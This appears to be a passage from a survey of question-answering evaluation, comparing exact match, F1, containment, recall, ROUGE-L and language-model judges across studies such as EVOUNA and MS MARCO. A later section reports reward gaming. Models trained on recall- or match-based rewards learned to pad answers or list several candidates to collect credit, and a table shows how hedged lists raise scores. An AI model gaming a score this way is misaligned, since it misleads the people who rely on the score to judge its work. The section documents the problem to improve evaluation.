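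| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 58.8 |

Zero-shot InstructGPT rose from 12.6% to 71.4%, and from last place to a tie for fourth. The few-shot version rose from 33.9% to 75.8%, and from eleventh place to first. DPR, the one purely extractive system, gained the least, at 12.9 points.

InstructGPT given 64 examples scores 21.3 points higher than InstructGPT without them under exact match, but only 4.4 points higher when people mark the answers. Most of the gain under exact match came from the model learning to reply in a few words.

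Kendall's tau between the exact match ranking and the human ranking is 0.23, and for F1 it is 0.37. The two InstructGPT versions account for most of the disagreement. Recalculating tau from the table without them gives about 0.66 for exact match. Exact match still ranked the ten retrieval-based systems tolerably well because they had all learned the style of the same dataset.

F1 did no better on newer models, matching people's right-or-wrong verdicts on only 28.5% of the answers that Balamurali and Cheng collected from them.

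Few-shot InstructGPT's first place is less certain than the general pattern. It leads FiD-KD and EMDR² by eight questions out of 301, or about 2.7 points, while sampling error alone is about five points either way for an accuracy near 75% on that many questions. Kamalloo and colleagues also ran only the base size of each retrieval system, and larger versions might have kept the lead.

The researchers marked the answers themselves, according to a footnote in the paper. Hiding the systems' names offers some protection against bias, but a chatty reply full of background detail would have been easy to recognise as InstructGPT's. The study can't show whether raters with no stake in the outcome would have accepted the same answers. Leniency can't plausibly explain a gain of 58.8 points, but the 2.7 points between first and second place could well depend on the annotators.

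### Why exact match missed 493 correct answers

Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted and exact match had not, extending the categories from EfficientQA.

| Reason for the mismatch | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 50.3% | "a virtual reality simulator" and "a virtual reality world" |
| – of which: a few words more or fewer | 11.4% | "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" |
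| – of which: the reference inside an explanation | 10.1% | "1995" and a sentence that ends with 1995 |
| – of which: another form of a name | 9.3% | "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" |
| Question that asks for a list or has many answers | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
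| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | 14% | "K'iche'" stored as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the right answer is "Mestizos" |

The taxonomy also has a category for numbers that agree exactly or roughly, such as "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees".

Only about 50 of the 493 answers failed exact match purely because an explanation surrounded the reference. Exact match missed about 177 correct answers from zero-shot InstructGPT alone, so most of that model's misses seem to have differed from the reference in some other way. Checking whether an answer contained the reference would have recovered a minority of those misses.

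The automatic markers recovered many more of the 493 answers, though BEM still rejected 217, the InstructGPT judge 149 and a GPT-4 judge 137. They did well on rewordings, numbers and levels of detail, but little better than exact match on ambiguous questions and wrong references, as one would expect since they receive the same faulty references.

The two model judges also had trouble with list questions. These questions made up 20.6% of exact match's failures, and the model judges also rejected about half of these answers, or more than 10% of all the failures. Model judges have since improved on list questions. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with lists as answers, a model judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 list elements, with a kappa of 0.79.

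Exact match still rejects many correct answers, even from models that follow instructions to be brief. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, told two newer models to give only a concise answer to questions from Natural Questions and two similar datasets. People judged 115 of the answers correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct ones (42%) and accepted none of the wrong ones.

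### Regular expressions as references

Many of these mismatches follow simple patterns, which suggests storing the reference as a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. A single expression can accept "1960", "July 1960" and "July 4, 1960". CuratedTREC, a dataset from the question-answering contests that the TREC evaluation series ran in the early 2000s, stores its answers this way. The answers lie in about a million news articles, most from the late 1990s.

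Kamalloo and colleagues ran seven of their systems on the 444 questions from 2002 and had people judge the 1,872 distinct answers. The two annotators disagreed on only 8.0% of them, perhaps because the dataset's makers had already removed ambiguous and outdated questions. The patterns were still too strict, but they scored systems only 9.9 points below human judgment on average. The gap for exact match on Natural Questions was 24 points, though that average covers all 12 systems, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Apart from the two InstructGPT versions, the systems ranked in the same order whether patterns, people, BEM or a model judge marked the answers.

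LCCmain2002, a heavily engineered statistical system from the 2002 contest, scored 88.1% by pattern matching, higher than both InstructGPT versions and about 20 points higher than the other modern systems. When people marked the modern answers, zero-shot InstructGPT scored 1.9 points above LCCmain2002 and the few-shot version 2.9 points above it. (The paper elsewhere gives the few-shot score as 92%, which would make the lead 3.9 points.) But people did not re-mark the 2002 answers. If the patterns also rejected some correct answers from 2002, the old system's true score is higher than 88.1% and InstructGPT's lead is smaller.

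### When the correction goes too far

Exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer, so nearly all its errors are rejections of correct ones. A model judge can make both kinds of error. Kamalloo and colleagues examined the 86 zero-shot InstructGPT answers that people had marked wrong and found that 47 contained statements that no source supported. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of these, BEM accepted 18 and the GPT-4 judge accepted 9.

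This is partly because zero-shot InstructGPT tended to write long answers with supplementary information, and any extra detail might be invented. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, it named Jack Nicholson and gave plenty of detail, although he won in 1976. A judge that has only the question, the reference and the answer can't look anything up. The InstructGPT judge was also marking answers from its own model, so the same error in the model could both produce a wrong answer and lead the judge to accept it. BEM doesn't share that model and still accepted 18, so shared errors can't be the whole explanation.

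The judge's overall score understates its errors because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel. The judge accepted 232 of the 301 zero-shot answers, while people accepted 215, a difference of 17. If at least 30 of the judge's 232 were wrong, at most 202 were right, so it also rejected at least 13 correct answers and made at least 43 errors in total.

Errors of this kind can replace one wrong ranking with another. The InstructGPT judge ranked zero-shot InstructGPT first among the 12 systems, 9.3 points ahead of the few-shot version, while people scored the few-shot version 4.4 points higher. BEM also scored the zero-shot version higher, by 4 points. The GPT-4 judge gave the two equal scores and ranked FiD-KD first. Still, all three automatic markers ranked the 12 systems much more like people than exact match did, with a tau of 0.70 for BEM, 0.75 for the InstructGPT judge and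 0.79 for the GPT-4 judge.

The GPT-4 judge also made odd errors. It rejected "Jermaine Jackson" as the singer with Michael Jackson on "Somebody's Watching Me", although the reference list contained that exact name. Twice it replied "No, the candidate is correct", which left its verdict unclear.

### EVOUNA and the two meanings of lexical matching

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) checked these results on a much larger scale in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. They collected answers from five systems to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and dropped questions with garbled references or answers that change over time. This left 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, with nearly 25,000 answers to judge. They call the resulting dataset EVOUNA.

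| System | Natural Questions, lexical | Natural Questions, people | TriviaQA, lexical | TriviaQA, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 78.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 84.45 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 89.6 |

The paper prints the human score first in each pair, as its text confirms. Wang and colleagues used two rules for the lexical scores. DPR + FiD's answers had to match a reference answer exactly. The four language models write longer answers, so theirs only had to contain one.

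This lenient rule doesn't penalize extra words, but it still scored the language models 14.5 to 17 points lower than human judges did on Natural Questions. That fits the evidence from the 2023 taxonomy that length was only part of the problem. The gap on TriviaQA was 7 to 8 points.

Wang and colleagues describe the lexical and human rankings as diverging significantly. In the scores above, the only change is on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT-3.5 overtakes DPR + FiD under human judgment. The TriviaQA order stays the same. The unequal rules can't explain the swap, because the lenient rule could only have raised DPR + FiD's lexical score. Another table in the paper lists different human scores and more reversals, but its figures conflict with the paper's reported precision and recall, which fit the scores above.

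EVOUNA also includes a case where a model judge was too strict. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 mark its own answers to Natural Questions, and it marked 58.8% correct, compared with 65.5% for people. The same version, which Kamalloo and colleagues call InstructGPT, was too lenient in their study, where it marked 77.1% of its own answers correct, compared with 71.4% for people.

The wording of the instructions may account for this. The judge in that study only had to say whether the candidate was correct, whereas Wang and colleagues told theirs to decide according to the question and the references, which invites a stricter comparison. They also found that changing the prompt made a large difference. On Bing Chat's answers, their judge agreed with people 69.5% of the time under the original prompt, 55.6% when it had to give a reason for its verdict, and 80.4% when it had to reason step by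 step first.

Long answers caused problems in both studies. The GPT-3.5 judge in EVOUNA agreed with people on 90% of answers of up to 35 tokens, 71% of those between 36 and 70 tokens, and only 40% of those above 175. DPR + FiD's answers averaged 4.8 tokens and Bing Chat's 49.7. On Bing Chat's answers to Natural Questions, the judge agreed with people less often than the simple search for a reference string, which agreed with them 82.3% of the time.

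The human verdicts in EVOUNA measure something narrower than those in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to judge answers by the question and the references, and kept factually wrong references if their format was sound. For the question of where the greasers live in the novel *The Outsiders*, the reference is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". GPT-3.5 replied that they live in a poor part of town called the East Side, and the annotator marked this wrong. Bing Chat's answer, which mentioned both Tulsa and the East Side, counted as correct.

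Feng and colleagues have since estimated how often this standard produces wrong labels. They sampled 998 EVOUNA answers and had two annotators label 400 of them by looking up the facts, without seeing the references. The annotators were unpaid colleagues and acquaintances, and their kappa was 0.74. By this estimate, about 30% of the answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect are factually correct, and about 4% of those it marks correct are not. Applying these rates to GPT-3.5's 65.5% on Natural Questions gives roughly 73%, close to the 71.4% that Kamalloo and colleagues found for the same model by fact-checking. The rates are averages over both datasets and all five systems, so the match is only suggestive.

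Fact-based labels also change the assessment of the automatic markers. On the EVOUNA sample, Feng and colleagues found that BEM was mainly too lenient, while recent model judges given only the reference answers were mainly too strict.

As in the other 2023 study, the researchers marked the answers themselves. Wang and colleagues assigned one person to the answers from DPR + FiD, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-3.5, another to ChatGPT-4 and a third to Bing Chat. A second person re-marked 500 answers from each set and agreed with the original verdict on 95.5% to 96.8% of the Natural Questions answers. Agreement was good, but Bing Chat leads ChatGPT-4 on Natural Questions by only 1.1 points, and two people with slightly different standards could produce a gap of that size between equally good systems.

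## Reading-comprehension answers re-marked by model judges in 2025

By 2025, language models could both answer questions and mark the answers, which made it easier to recheck several benchmarks at once. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had eight models answer 4,193 reading-comprehension questions, then compared exact match and F1 scores with the verdicts of three model judges. Every question came with its passage, so the answering models did not need to rely on memory.

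### Eight models, three judges and 1,288 human marks

The questions come from four datasets whose official scores are exact match and F1. Quoref tests whether a system can work out whom a pronoun or description refers to, and DROP requires counting or arithmetic. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA contain questions that require combining several facts. The team left out yes-or-no questions, which exact match handles well.

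The answering models were a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Mistral, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The judges were Mistral 7B v0.3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, where the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each judge received six worked examples, followed by the question, the reference, the answer and the passage, and labelled the answer correct or incorrect. In the main results, exact matches counted as correct and the judge marked only the remaining answers. Scores changed very little when the judge marked every answer.

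To check the judges, two of the researchers marked the eight models' answers to 200 questions, with one person marking each question. They discarded 39 questions because the reference was wrong, which left 161 questions and 1,288 answers. The judges were therefore compared with humans only on questions with sound references, but the full datasets also include questions with faulty ones, perhaps a fifth of the total.

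The team measured agreement with people by Pearson correlation, averaged here over the eight answering models:

| Marker | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| Token F1, counting 0.5 or more as correct | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B judge | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B judge | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B judge | 0.85 |

Lowering the F1 cut-off to 0.3 raises its correlation to 0.45, in line with what Bulian and colleagues found on SQuAD.

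The correlation for exact match is probably too low. Ho and colleagues could not calculate it for Llama 3.1 70B, because none of that model's answers in the sample matched a reference. But the model matched the reference on 61% of all Quoref questions and 34% of all DROP questions, so a random sample would almost certainly have included dozens of matches. The sample seems to contain too many questions on which exact match fails, which would also lower the correlation for F1.

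Removing the passage from the judge's input raised the best judge's correlation from 0.85 to 0.91. Ho and colleagues conclude that the wording and set-up of the prompt matter little, which is fair for the Qwen judge but not for the Mistral judge, whose correlation ranged from 0.65 to 0.80 depending on the prompt.

### Rankings that changed

The judges raised every model's score, but by very different amounts. These are the DROP results:

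| Model | Exact match | F1 | Llama judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 45.6 | 56.0 | 80.1 | 75.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.4 | 49.2 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2 | 50.8 | 87.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0 | 45.1 | 62.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.1 | 27.1 | 54.4 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 13.9 | 25.6 | 84.6 | 78.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.6 | 11.3 | 49.4 | 40.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.1 | 8.8 | 72.4 | 60.6 |

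Gemma 2 9B beats Qwen 2 72B by 26.5 points under exact match but loses by 8.3 under the Qwen judge. The judge's bias towards its own model family can't explain the reversal, because the Llama and Mistral judges also put Qwen 2 72B ahead, by 9.8 and 4.5 points respectively. The ranking of the two models also reverses on the other three datasets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, for example, Gemma 2 9B leads by 52.7 to 33.1 under exact match and trails by 68.6 to 78.5 under the Qwen judge.

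Exact match also obscures the effect of model size. It ranks Qwen 2 7B above a model ten times larger from the same family, and scores the two Llama models almost equally. The Qwen judge puts the larger Qwen model about 30 points ahead and the larger Llama model about 25 points ahead. For the eight models on DROP, Kendall's tau between the exact match and Qwen judge rankings is only 0.36.

The judges sometimes disagree. On Quoref, the Llama judge accepted 80.5% of Mistral 7B's answers, while the Qwen judge accepted 57.9%. The Llama judge ranked Mistral 7B above Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B, but the Qwen judge ranked it last. A single judge's ranking therefore needs checking against human marks, especially when two models have similar scores.

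### Job titles and self-preference

The Qwen judge's correlation with human markers was 0.90 on numbers, 0.86 on names and 0.77 on places, but only 0.35 on job titles. The job-title figure comes from 72 answers to nine questions, though the examples suggest a real weakness. One question asks which profession two film-makers shared, and the reference is "actor". A model listed five occupations, beginning with "actor". The judge accepted the list, but the human marker rejected it because the question asks only for what the two had in common. The judge also accepted "hip hop artist" where the reference names a professional wrestler, actor and hip hop musician. Both answers overlap with the reference, but the first has too many items and the second too few.

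The judge is lenient towards partial lists, which is almost the reverse of the problem in 2023, when model judges rejected many correct answers to list questions. Here the reference contains the full list, and the judge has to decide how much of it an answer must cover.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own answers. They had seven models mark answers from four of the seven, and counted the cases in which a model accepted its own answer while the other six judges rejected it. These cases made up 5.8% of the answers that failed exact match for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.6% for Qwen 2 7B, and under 0.3% for the two larger models. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B was asked for Abigail's nickname, answered "Abigail", and marked that correct, although the reference answer was "Abby".

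The team concludes there is no self-preference, and the evidence for the larger models fits that conclusion. For Llama 3.1 8B, the test can't separate favouritism from poor marking. A weak judge would sometimes be the only one to accept a wrong answer, whoever wrote it, and the study does not report how often Llama 3.1 8B did this with other models' answers.

### How much of the gap comes from the prompt

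The models may have lost marks because the prompt told them to reason step by step and put the answer between two tags, but did not ask for a short answer or a phrase from the passage. Models often put whole sentences between the tags. When the reference was "2", one wrote that two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made. Mixtral 8x7B's exact match score of 0.1 on DROP, about one question in a thousand, reflects the format of its answers more than its arithmetic.

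Other experiments show that wording alone can produce gaps of this size. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, gave GPT-4o-mini three different answering prompts on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. Average F1 was 18.7 under one prompt, 36.1 under another and 52.9 under one that asked for terse answers. *SanSi* (2026) tested several versions of the reward used to train a question-answering model. One version lengthened the average answer from 2.6 words to 5.5. Exact match fell from 32.5 before training to 9.6 after, and F1 fell by 10.4 points, but a grader marked 37.5% of the answers correct, compared with 37.0% before training.

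The objection therefore holds for the size of the gaps. Ho and colleagues did not test a short-answer prompt, so their study can't show how much of the gaps would remain, but other results suggest that a good deal would. When Feng and colleagues told models to be concise, exact match still missed about two-fifths of the correct answers. Their counts give a correlation of 0.45 between exact match and human judgments, about twice the average in Ho's study but well below that of any of the model judges there. The two studies used different datasets, so the comparison is rough.

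The objection doesn't justify the rankings either. All eight models received the same prompt, as they would on an ordinary leaderboard, and exact match favored the ones that happened to give short answers.

### Asking for a short answer, or shortening it afterwards

The simplest way to keep using span references is to ask models for only a few words. When models comply, simple string matching can work very well. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) instructed models to reply briefly and exactly, then scored each answer by whether it contained the reference. A manual check of 200 answers found that this rule had scored all of them correctly. Most of the questions asked for a single entity, such as the English city where Judi Dench was born, and wrong answers tended to name a different one.

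Format instructions can also lead to scoring errors. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how systems should answer when their sources conflict, asked models to list possible answers, most likely first, separated by a vertical bar. The scorer kept only the first item. Llama 3.1 8B often used the bar to separate a name from a value, as in "Piqray | 300 MG", so the scorer discarded the requested value. Scoring the whole answer raised the model's result on one benchmark from 14.0 to 27.5.

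Evaluators can also let systems answer freely and then shorten every answer in the same way. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) does this before calculating F1 and BLEU-1, so that a system's prompt has less influence on its score. Shortening can introduce errors, for instance by turning a hedged reply into a firm one.

### Containment

Containment gives an answer full marks if the reference appears anywhere in it after normalisation, so a correct answer inside a longer sentence still counts. Researchers on retrieval-augmented generation use it widely, but under different names. Dong, Lin and Ding (2026), in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, call it accuracy and report it beside exact match and F1. Others call it exact match, including Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEER*, and *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*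 (2026). Two papers can therefore report exact match on the same dataset but use different measures.

*Not One Belief* (2026), a study of question answering in conversation, notes that containment credits an answer that names the reference only to reject it. For example, when the correct answer is Edward Hopper, a response that gives Norman Rockwell and adds that it was not Hopper is marked correct. The researchers still kept containment as their main score because their model judge failed the accuracy test they had set for it in advance.

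Some versions also apply the rule in reverse, accepting an answer that appears within the reference. The reverse rule would accept "rain" for "infrequent rain", the SQuAD error described earlier. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) removed it and rescored Llama 3.2 3B's answers to 35,821 questions. The score of the paper's own method fell by 0.3 points and those of two comparison methods fell by 1.2 and 1.5, so the reverse rule had inflated some methods' scores more than others.

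### Recall instead of F1

Unlike F1, which also includes precision, recall does not penalize extra words. The answer "John F. Kennedy" has a recall of 1 against the reference "John Kennedy", but it fails containment because the middle initial interrupts the string.

Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, tested recall on 1,200 answers from four models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2). The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TopiOCQA, a set of conversational questions, and the models received passages that included the one with the answer. Two of four graduate students marked each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The students agreed on 92.4% of the answers and judged 961 of them correct.

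| Score | Average on correct answers | Average on wrong answers | Spearman correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Token F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Containment | – | – | 0.53 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 judge | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

Recall did better than any other word-overlap score, and better than BEM, which reached 0.54. Adlakha and colleagues looked at 448 correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or less and found that 61% were just more elaborate than the reference, a problem recall can fix. Another 11% gave an open-ended question a valid answer that the reference did not include, and recall does little for those.

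Recall also changed the rankings. On the open version of Natural Questions, FiD, the retrieval system trained on that dataset, scored 46.6 under exact match, while GPT-3.5 scored 1.4 and Llama-2 0.6. Under recall, Llama-2 led with 59.3, followed by GPT-3.5 with 58.0 and FiD with 54.5. The true differences may be smaller, because a long answer is more likely to include a reference word by chance, and wrong answers averaged 0.23 under recall.

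Adlakha and colleagues warn that recall is easy to exploit. An answer and its negation can score the same. With span references, a system can exploit recall even more simply by copying out the whole passage, which gets a recall of 1 on every question the passage answers and also passes containment.

### Answers that list several candidates

A system can exploit these scores without copying the passage. Suppose it has narrowed the answer to three one-word candidates, one of which is right, and assigns them equal probability. It can give one or list all three.

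| Score | Expected score for naming one | Score for listing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.33 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Containment or recall | 0.33 | 1.00 |

F1 reduces the benefit of listing several candidate answers but does not remove it. With *k* equally likely candidates, naming one scores 1/*k* on average and listing them all scores 2/(*k* + 1), which is higher whenever *k* is more than 1. Only exact match gives the list a lower score than a single guess.

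The scoring method matters most when the score is also the training reward, because the model learns whatever raises it. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), an early reward based on matching led the model to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. The researchers called this reward exact match, though a strict exact match would have given long answers no credit. They later switched to F1. *MaskSearch* (2025) used recall as a reward, and the model filled its answers with irrelevant information. A length penalty shortened them, but the model then listed candidate answers within the limit. Replacing recall and the penalty with a model judge raised the final score by 34.7 points over recall alone and 19.5 over recall with the penalty. A model also marked the final test, which may have favoured the system trained with a similar judge.

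*Don't Pick a Winner* describes a system with a component trained to choose between candidate answers. The training labels counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference, and the component learned to prefer long answers that named several entities. Under a strict rule, the system's score on one benchmark fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the scores of the systems it was compared with moved by only a few points. The researchers recommend comparing answer lengths across systems, which would have revealed the problem. Of the system's answers counted as correct, 435 were longer than six words, compared with 32 for a plain reader.

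*GRASP* (2026) scores only the last tagged answer in a response, so a model can't earn credit by tagging several guesses. A model could still put a list inside the last tag, but a grader with a separate label for hedged answers can catch that. The grader in *SanSi* used such a label for at most 0.7% of answers, which is good evidence that the longer answers there were not hedged guesses.

### Current models scored both ways

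*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) reports both F1 and a GPT-5 judge's score for the same answers from newer models. The 50 questions are about research papers, and experts copied or wrote the short reference answers. Each model read either 11 whole papers or three paragraphs that a search picked from them. The judge could give half marks.

| Model | Whole papers, F1 | Whole papers, judge | Three paragraphs, F1 | Three paragraphs, judge |
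|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.7 | 65.0 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.3 | 61.0 | 49.3 | 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.2 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.8 | 53.0 | 38.6 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 | 37.7 | 48.0 | 35.7 | 46.0 |

When models read whole papers, their F1 scores are 10 to 15 points lower than the judge's scores, but both rank the five models in the same order. They agree partly because 12 of the questions have no answer in the papers, and both methods mark a reply of "unanswerable" as either right or wrong. On the 38 answerable questions, the gap grows to 14 to 20 points and the order changes slightly.

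Banerjee and colleagues say that the judge and F1 also rank the reading conditions in the same order, but their figures contain exceptions. Sonnet 4.5 scores 8.8 points higher on F1 with three paragraphs than with whole papers, but 1 point lower under the judge. GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher on F1 with the paragraphs, but 7 points higher under the judge with whole papers. With 50 questions, a difference of 7 points is only three or four answers, so neither case is firm evidence of a reversal. Still, a researcher choosing between two designs could reach a different conclusion depending on the score.

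Newer judges agree with people more closely than the 2025 average might suggest. In *MemLens* (2026), a memory test for models that handle images and text, the judge matched the consensus of three people on 93.6% of 484 answers. It was too lenient on answers of one to three words, which the researchers had to correct for. On the short list items in *ListQA*, a simple word-overlap rule agreed with people 89.3% of the time, only 3.5 points less often than the judge.

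### When exact match agrees with people

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, rates exact match's correlation with human judgment as "very high" for extractive question answering, and F1's as "high". That seems hard to square with correlations of 0.22 and 0.27, but a short calculation shows when it could be true. Suppose exact match never accepts a wrong answer, half of all answers are right, and exact match rejects a share *r* of the right ones. Its correlation with human verdicts is then

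√((1 − r) / (1 + r))

If half of the answers are right and exact match accepts no wrong ones, its correlation with correctness is 0.90 when it rejects 10% of the right answers. The correlation is 0.64 when it rejects 42%, as with the concise answers that Feng and colleagues collected. It is 0.35 when it rejects 78%, as in the study by Adlakha and colleagues. The correlation falls further when more than half of the answers are right, as is now usual.

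A very high correlation therefore requires systems that copy short strings, questions with one natural answer, such as a name, and enough references to cover the different ways of writing it. Correlations can also be high across whole systems but not for single answers. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated above 0.85 with human judgments when comparing systems on text questions, but were much less reliable on individual answers. The researchers suggest that the high correlation is due to the many named entities among the answers. Ho's DROP table shows that little of this agreement carries over to systems that differ in how much they write.

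## MS MARCO: short answers written by editors

Containment, recall and model judges keep the span references but change how an answer is compared with them. Microsoft instead paid editors to write the reference answers. In *MS MARCO*, Nguyen, Rosenberg and colleagues (2016) argued that one string from a document often can't answer a real question, and that people prefer an answer they can read on its own.

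### How the editors worked

The questions are anonymised queries that people submitted to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A classifier selected the queries whose users wanted an answer rather than a particular website, and a search system supplied about ten passages from web pages for each. An editor read the passages, marked the useful ones and wrote an answer, or recorded that the passages didn't contain one. More than half of the queries, such as how to cook a turkey, need a description or explanation as the answer, and only 3% need a person. In SQuAD, a third of the answers are names.

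The first release, in December 2016, had 100,000 questions and a million passages. By April 2018, according to Microsoft, the dataset had over a million questions and about 182,000 "well-formed" answers, which are meant to make sense when a smart speaker reads them aloud. To produce these, a second editor reviewed an existing answer and rewrote it if it had poor grammar, copied too much of a passage, or didn't make sense without the question. For the query "tablespoon in cup", the short answer is "16" and the well-formed one is "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup."

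Nishida, Saito and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Style Generative Reading Comprehension*, give the sizes of the later version:

| | Training | Development |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 808,731 | 101,093 |
| With an answer | 503,370 (62%) | 55,636 (55%) |
| With a well-formed answer | 153,725 (19%) | 12,467 (12%) |

The ordinary answers average 13.1 words and the well-formed ones 16.6. Most questions have one reference answer, but some have several. In 2016 the team planned to add 1,000 to 5,000 more questions with several reference answers.

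Nguyen and colleagues say that they audited the answers regularly for accuracy, but give no error rate, pay or time per answer. A similar project suggests how much work such answers take. For *DuReader* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the Chinese search company Baidu had about 800 workers and 52 experts write and check 420,000 answers to 200,000 Chinese search queries. This took 51,408 hours, or about 15 minutes per question, compared with 80 seconds for Natural Questions. Experts reviewed every answer and judged about 90% of the workers' first answers correct. Other experts then rechecked samples until accuracy reached 95%.

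A large share of MS MARCO questions have no reference answer. Gupta and MacAvaney (2022), in *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO*, inspected 150 of them. In 20 cases, a passage shown to the editor fully answered the question, so a system that answered correctly would have no reference to match. Only four questions were inherently unanswerable. For most of the others, the ten passages the search system retrieved did not contain the answer. In the development set, 47% of description questions have no reference answer, compared with 28% of questions about places. The written references therefore over-represent questions that one search system handled well in the late 2010s.

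### From exact match to ROUGE-L

Exact match makes little sense for a 13-word reference, so Nguyen and colleagues kept accuracy for numeric answers and used ROUGE-L and BLEU for longer ones. ROUGE-L became the main score on the leaderboard.

The tablespoon question shows how ROUGE-L behaves. The balanced version is token F1 with *L*, the length of the longest shared sequence, in place of the number of shared words (*n* and *g* are still the lengths of the answer and the reference):

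ROUGE-L = 2L / (n + g)

The well-formed reference has seven words. Take the answer "A cup holds 16 tablespoons", which has five. Four of its words also occur in the reference, but in a different order, so the longest shared sequence is only two words ("16 tablespoons" or "a cup"). The score is 2 × 2 / (5 + 7) = 0.33. Other answers score as follows:

| Answer | Against "16" | Against the well-formed reference |
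|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| There are 16 tablespoons in a cup | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| A cup holds 16 tablespoons | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| There are 8 tablespoons in a cup | 0.00 | 0.86 |

Evaluators often give recall slightly more weight, which would change these scores by less than 0.05.

The length ceiling remains, but a short answer now also loses points against a full-sentence reference. Like F1, ROUGE-L treats all words alike. The wrong answer in the last row matches six of the seven words in the well-formed reference, missing only the word that the person asking wanted to know. Longer references make this problem worse, because the words that carry the answer make up a smaller part of the total.

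More reference answers would help account for differences in wording. Nguyen and colleagues proposed a version of BLEU that allows for different phrasings, but it needs many reference answers per question, each written by a different editor.

### An extractive system on written references

In 2017, a system that could only extract text scored higher on MS MARCO than the generative models Nguyen and colleagues had tried, even though editors wrote the reference answers. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, tested FastQA, a small neural network that can only select a string from the passages. They trained it on the 67.2% of questions whose reference occurs word for word in a passage, then tested it on all questions, including the roughly 7% that need a yes or no. It scored 32.1 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, and a slightly larger version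 scored 33.7. Nguyen and colleagues' best generative model scored 11.9, though on a subset of the questions.

Within a few months, better extraction models had raised the scores further, and Microsoft researchers had combined the two approaches. *S-Net* (Tan, Wei and colleagues, 2017) first extracts the string that best answers the question, then passes that string, the question and the passage to a second network that writes the answer.

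| System | ROUGE-L | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| FastQA, extraction | 32.1 | 34.0 |
| FastQA, larger version | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| S-Net, extraction only | 41.5 | 44.1 |
| S-Net, extraction then composition | 45.2 | 43.8 |
| People | 47 | 46 |

Composition raised ROUGE-L by 3.8 points but slightly lowered BLEU-1, and it helped only when added to extraction. When Tan and colleagues had a network compose answers directly from the question and all the passages, it scored 28.8 on the development set, compared with 42.2 for extraction alone.

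To see where the gain came from, they grouped the development questions by the highest ROUGE-L that any single string from the passages could reach:

| Best possible score from one string | Share of questions | Extraction only | Extraction then composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.95% | 50.74 | 49.59 |
| 80 to 100 | 20.06% | 40.95 | 41.16 |
| 60 to 80 | 5.78% | 31.21 | 33.21 |
| 40 to 60 | 1.54% | 21.97 | 22.44 |
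| 20 to 40 | 0.29% | 13.47 | 13.49 |
| Below 20 | 8.38% | 0.01 | 49.18 |

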